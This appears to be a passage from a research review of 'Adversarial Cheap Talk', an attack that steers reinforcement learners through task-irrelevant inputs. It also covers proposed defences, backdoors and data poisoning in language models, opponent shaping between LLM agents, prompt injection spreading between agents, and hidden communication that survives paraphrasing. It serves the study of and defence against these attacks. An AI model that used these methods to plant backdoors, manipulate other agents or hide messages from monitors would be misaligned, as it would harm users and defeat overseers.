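This version of ACT has two message functions with separate parameters. The function $f_\phi$ sends messages while the victim learns, and $f_\psi$ takes over once the victim's parameters are fixed. One evaluation goes as follows:

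1. ES draws noise for both sets of parameters and forms a candidate pair, $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$.
2. A new victim trains from scratch with messages from $f_{\phi_n}$. It uses PPO and pursues its own reward, as before.
3. Training stops, and $f_{\psi_n}$ replaces $f_{\phi_n}$ on the channel.
4. The victim plays further episodes without learning, and the pair receives a score for how well the victim's behaviour serves the adversary's goal.

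ES scores all the candidates, then updates $\phi$ and $\psi$ together. It therefore scores messages sent during training only by how controllable they leave the victim afterwards. The test-time function has one attempt at each victim and no access to its parameters, so it can't search for inputs that happen to disrupt that particular network.

The effect is clearest in Reacher, where the victim trains to move an arm to a blue target. When the test-time messages replace the training ones, the arm goes to a yellow target instead. The victim's reward never involved the yellow target, so the adversary must be directing the arm through the four message numbers. In Cartpole, the adversary makes the victim keep the cart at a chosen place on the track, and in Pendulum, hold the rod at a chosen angle away from the vertical.

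Lu and colleagues report near-optimal control over victims that the adversary had not encountered before. Several things could produce this result, and the comparisons help distinguish them.

The simplest comparison keeps the victim the same and changes only the messages. With the training messages on the channel, the victims in the videos generally did their own task well. With the test-time messages, the same victims immediately pursued the adversary's goal, without further training. The victims had therefore learned their task, but which goal they pursued depended on which message function was on the channel.

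That leaves open whether the training messages were necessary. There is a reason to doubt that an adversary could steer any network through two spare inputs without them. If a channel carries only zeros during training, the weights attached to it receive no gradient and keep their random starting values. Each victim would then respond to a new message in its own arbitrary way, and an adversary that could not see the weights would not know what to send. Random training messages do change those weights, but nothing pushes different victims towards the same response.

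In Pendulum, Lu and colleagues trained 10 victims with the learned $f_\phi$ and compared them with victims whose training messages came from a random function. They picked states at random, varied the message in each, and recorded the policy's output. For the victims trained with the learned function, changing the message produced a wide range of actions, and all 10 responded in nearly the same way. The adversary needs the wide range to steer a victim's actions through messages, and it needs the agreement between victims to steer one it has never inspected.

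The *Submission Appendix* has a Cartpole version, which tracks the probability that the victim pushes left. The learned training messages also made the victim's response to a given message similar across states. This is more direct evidence about mechanism than the gradient test offers for harm during training, because the researchers changed the message while holding the state and the victim fixed.

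"Not met before" has a narrow meaning in these results. A new victim had different starting parameters and experience, but it had the same kind of network, used PPO and faced the same task as the victims on which the adversary had trained. Lu and colleagues report no test of whether a finished adversary works on a victim with another architecture or learning algorithm. The preliminary DQN curves in the online appendix don't answer this, because the paper does not state whether the adversary was retrained for DQN or carried over from PPO. If it was retrained, the curves concern whether ACT can be applied to another kind of learner, which is much easier to achieve when the attacker already knows what the victim is.

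## How far the result carries to interacting AI agents

Lu and colleagues argue in an appendix that nobody has to add a channel for the adversary's messages, because learners already train on inputs that outsiders can influence. The real channels they had in mind were billboards in driving footage, tags in recommender systems and orders far from the market price. They are replying to the objection that no designer would let a stranger append numbers to a learner's inputs, and that the intrusion would be easy to spot.

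Vischer and colleagues had found that an agent needs only two of the four numbers in the Cartpole state to learn the best policy. Lu and colleagues therefore ran a version with no appended messages, in which the adversary perturbed the other two numbers instead. The effect was similar to that of the cheap talk channel. The adversary doesn't need to know which inputs are useless, because control over a useful input only makes it stronger.

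That reply works for a benchmark, but the real examples fit the Cheap Talk MDP less well. ACT computes a message from the full current state at every step, but a billboard's owner cannot see what a car's sensors record. With a fixed poster, the message varies only with the car's location, which gives an adversary much less control. Tags fit better because the person who uploads an item knows its contents and can choose the tag accordingly. But uploaders control only the tags on their own items, and if users can see the tags, the tags may change what users click on and so affect the reward.

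Distant orders may not be cheap talk, because other traders can see them and react, which changes the dynamics of the market. Learning agents can exploit markets in this broader sense. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading agent that was rewarded only for profit and learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. That agent misled others about market conditions rather than disrupting how they learn.

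The examples make it plausible that outsiders control many of a learner's inputs, but not that anyone could run ACT through those inputs. Lu and colleagues claim little more. They write that their fixed adversary is more relevant to studying odd failures in reinforcement learning, and that most popular attacks in machine learning are impractical.

### Two defences

Lu and colleagues suggest that designers first use their knowledge of the task to remove inputs that an outsider could control. If an input really is cheap talk, removing it doesn't lower the best return the agent can achieve.

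These inputs are hard to find without such knowledge. Some methods identify features that are irrelevant to a task, but ACT's messages are functions of the state and so contain relevant information. Suppose a message in Cartpole were a disguised copy of the pole's angle. A statistical test would show that it predicts the right action. A trained victim might also do worse if someone removed the message, because it had learned to use it, and the designer could easily conclude that the input was valuable.

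Weaker defenses look unpromising. Limiting the size of the numbers in the messages wouldn't protect the victims in the experiments, because their version of PPO rescales every input. Removing only some of the suspect inputs may not help much either. In Cartpole, giving the adversary more message channels barely increased the harm, which suggests that an attacker needs only a few.

A more direct check would be to train a second victim without the suspect inputs and compare the two. This could expose an adversary that slows learning, though it requires another training run. It would probably miss an adversary that was preparing to take control later, because the victims in experiments with that kind of adversary generally learned their own task well.

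The other defence that Lu and colleagues propose addresses this later control. It consists of detecting inputs unlike those the victim met in training. When the adversary switches to its test-time messages, the victim starts to observe combinations of state and message that it has never met. The detector would have to examine the combination, because the message alone might have been common in training. One way to do this would be to fit a model $\hat{f}$ that predicts the message from the state, and raise an alarm whenever

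$$\lVert m - \hat{f}(s) \rVert > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. In a Cheap Talk MDP this should work fairly well, because the training messages contain no randomness. Real tags and billboards change for innocent reasons, so the same detector would either raise many false alarms or need a threshold loose enough to let some attacks through.

Detection does not prevent harm during training, because the adversary uses the same function from the first step and the detector learns to treat its messages as normal. Lu and colleagues tested neither defence and call for more robust and practical ones.

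### Backdoors that need more access

Most other recent backdoor research gives the attacker more access than ACT does, and the resulting backdoors are harder to find. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss two examples involving language models. In Davies and colleagues' 2025 work, the attacker can submit training examples to a company's fine-tuning service, which adapts an existing model to a customer's data. Each example looks harmless, and checks that examine one example at a time fail to flag them. In Draguns and colleagues' 2024 work, the attacker can build a backdoor into the network's parameters. The backdoor stays inactive until it receives the right trigger, and standard analysis tools cannot detect it.

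ACT's adversary has neither kind of access, and its backdoor is less well hidden. In the Pendulum test, Lu and colleagues varied only the message. A designer could run the same test on any input that should not matter. If the agent responded strongly, that would not prove that anyone had planted a backdoor, but it would be a good reason to retrain without that input.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend limiting the damage from backdoors that no test can find. The environment can restrict an agent's permissions and resources, whatever the agent has learned. For a robot arm, this might mean a separate controller that keeps it out of certain areas. Such a limit would also work against an ACT adversary, but the adversary could still steer the arm within the permitted area.

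### Language models that shape each other through play

The victims in ACT were small networks trained from scratch. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025) provides the best evidence that one language model can shape another's learning. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and learned with PPO by adjusting a small set of added parameters.

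The shaper and its opponent played simple two-player games. An episode lasted 20 rounds, and a trial consisted of five episodes in each of five parallel games. The opponent updated its parameters after every episode, while the shaper updated only after the whole trial, as in M-FOS. The shaper's prompt contained the previous round's moves and how often each combination of moves had occurred in the trial. The shaper could therefore detect changes in the opponent's behaviour, but it had no access to the opponent's parameters.

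In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses one to them if the coins differ. In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt stag get 4 each and two who hunt hare get 1 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 3.

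| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

These are average rewards per round after training, over five independent runs with a shaper. There were five or ten comparison runs, depending on the game.

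In the prisoner's dilemma, the two averages imply that the shaper defected while the opponent cooperated in roughly 97 of every 100 rounds. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by always defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly towards zero.

The shaper saw more of the past than its opponent did, so the researchers tested whether this explained the result by giving an ordinary learner a count of the moves so far in each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma the learner still ended up at 1.00, and in matching pennies it still roughly broke even. In chicken it seemed to gain, with 2.60 against its opponent's 1.38. But when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, which changed how the opponent tended to play at the start,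 the learner did worse, with 1.00 against 3.00. Extra information within an episode was therefore not enough to explain the shaper's result.

The results show that shaping is possible for language models, but they give less evidence about whether a trained shaper could exploit an opponent it hasn't trained with. The researchers evaluated each shaper against its training opponent, whereas Lu and colleagues tested their adversaries on new victims. Shaping also worked very well against opponents with different starting habits, but the researchers trained a separate shaper for each of those opponents and varied the shaper's learning settings between games and opponents.

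The other limitation, which matters more for a comparison with ACT, is that the players could not talk. Each move was a single fixed token, such as "C" or "D", that directly determined both players' rewards. ShapeLLM therefore demonstrates shaping through play, as in M-FOS, and provides no evidence about shaping through messages that do not change the rewards. The researchers suggest that negotiation or signalling in natural language could strengthen or weaken the effect, and leave this for future work.

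### Influence in a conversation and influence on the weights

In ShapeLLM, as in ACT, the lasting change is in the learner's weights. Most research on harmful messages between language models instead studies models with fixed weights, whose behavior changes for as long as the message stays in their context, the text they are currently working from. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Tiwari in which a malicious instruction spread through a group of agents because each compromised agent passed it on. The instruction could reach many agents without changing any agent's weights, and deleting it from their contexts and stored memories should remove its influence.

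At test time, ACT resembles an attack that gives a language model malicious instructions, since the victim's parameters are fixed and only its inputs change. But ACT's victim responds as the adversary wants because of the messages it received during training. A language model follows a malicious instruction because it has learned to follow instructions in general, so the attacker doesn't need access to its training.

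CaMeL, a defence that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues discuss, protects an agent while it works. It uses one model to plan from the user's request and another, with no access to tools, to read untrusted text. In a standard test, it stopped nearly all the malicious instructions while completing about as many tasks as an agent without it. But CaMeL was not designed to protect later training. If the developer trains a model on records of the same conversations, the untrusted text can still affect the model's weights.

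*Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues (July 2025), comes closer to ACT because it studies how training on apparently irrelevant data changes a model's weights. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out references to it. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models.

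A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $D$ contain the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $D\Delta_T$. One small step towards matching them moves the student by $\Delta_S = \alpha D^T D \Delta_T$, and

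$$\Delta_S^T \Delta_T = \alpha \lVert D \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Under this approximation, imitating the teacher on any data never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's. The data can be about numbers even if the change in the teacher was about owls, because the same parameters affect the model's output on both. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind.

ACT also works through shared parameters, and its adversary also relies on the victim being built like the networks it practised on. But in subliminal learning the student learns to produce the teacher's numbers, whereas ACT's victim receives messages as extra inputs while learning something else. The teacher passes on a trait of its own without selecting numbers for their effect on the student, while an ACT adversary chooses its messages for their effect on the victim and can pursue a goal unrelated to its own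 behaviour. Subliminal learning therefore makes it more believable that irrelevant-looking data can change a language model, but nobody in that work was steering the change.

Filtering is difficult in language for much the same reason as in ACT, because the suspect and useful parts of a message are mixed together. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report an attempt to disrupt hidden signals between cooperating agents by paraphrasing everything they wrote to each other. Without paraphrasing, the agents fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts to build small computer games. They fully succeeded in only 4 with one kind of paraphrasing and 3 with another, and some hidden communication was still possible.

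### Shaping as a threat and as a tool

Two broad surveys of the risks from interacting AI agents treat opponent shaping in nearly opposite ways. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list it among possible remedies for conflict, in which agents whose interests partly differ end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone. Some proposed remedies pay agents to cooperate. Shaping might achieve the same without payments, by changing what the other agents learn. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet really transferred these ideas to language model agents or real-world settings. Eight months later, ShapeLLM began applying them to language model agents, but only in small games.

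Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list shaping, in which one agent coercively influences another's training, as a form of exploitation. They also class it as a long-running attack that may look harmless the whole time it is being observed. Their main example is M-FOS, from a paper Schroeder de Witt co-wrote, and they include its cooperative result in the coin game as well as its extortion.

The two surveys and the ShapeLLM paper cite M-FOS but not "Adversarial Cheap Talk", though Foerster contributed to the first survey. As a result, they discuss shaping mainly as something an agent does by taking part in a shared task. The surveys also cover corrupted training data and hidden messages, but they don't connect these with shaping through inputs that have no effect on the task.

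The helpful results matter as much as the harmful ones. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners settled on hunting hare, while every run with a shaper settled on hunting stag. Both players gained, and the shaper needed no special reward, because its own was highest when they coordinated. In the prisoner's dilemma, which was harder, the shaper brought about mutual cooperation when it received a bonus for it. When the researchers instead rewarded it with the sum of both players' points, it cooperated while its opponent defected. M-FOS had led its partners to full cooperation with a very similar reward, so a benevolent goal helps in some settings but lets the opponent exploit the shaper in others.

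ACT's ally has a more limited use. A developer who wants an agent to learn faster can change its rewards, network or training data, so they have no reason to rely only on extra inputs. The ally would also have to save later agents at least as much training time as its many practice runs took. It makes most sense for an outsider who wants to help a learner but can only change those inputs. A designer who removes every input that outsiders control would block that helper as well as attackers.
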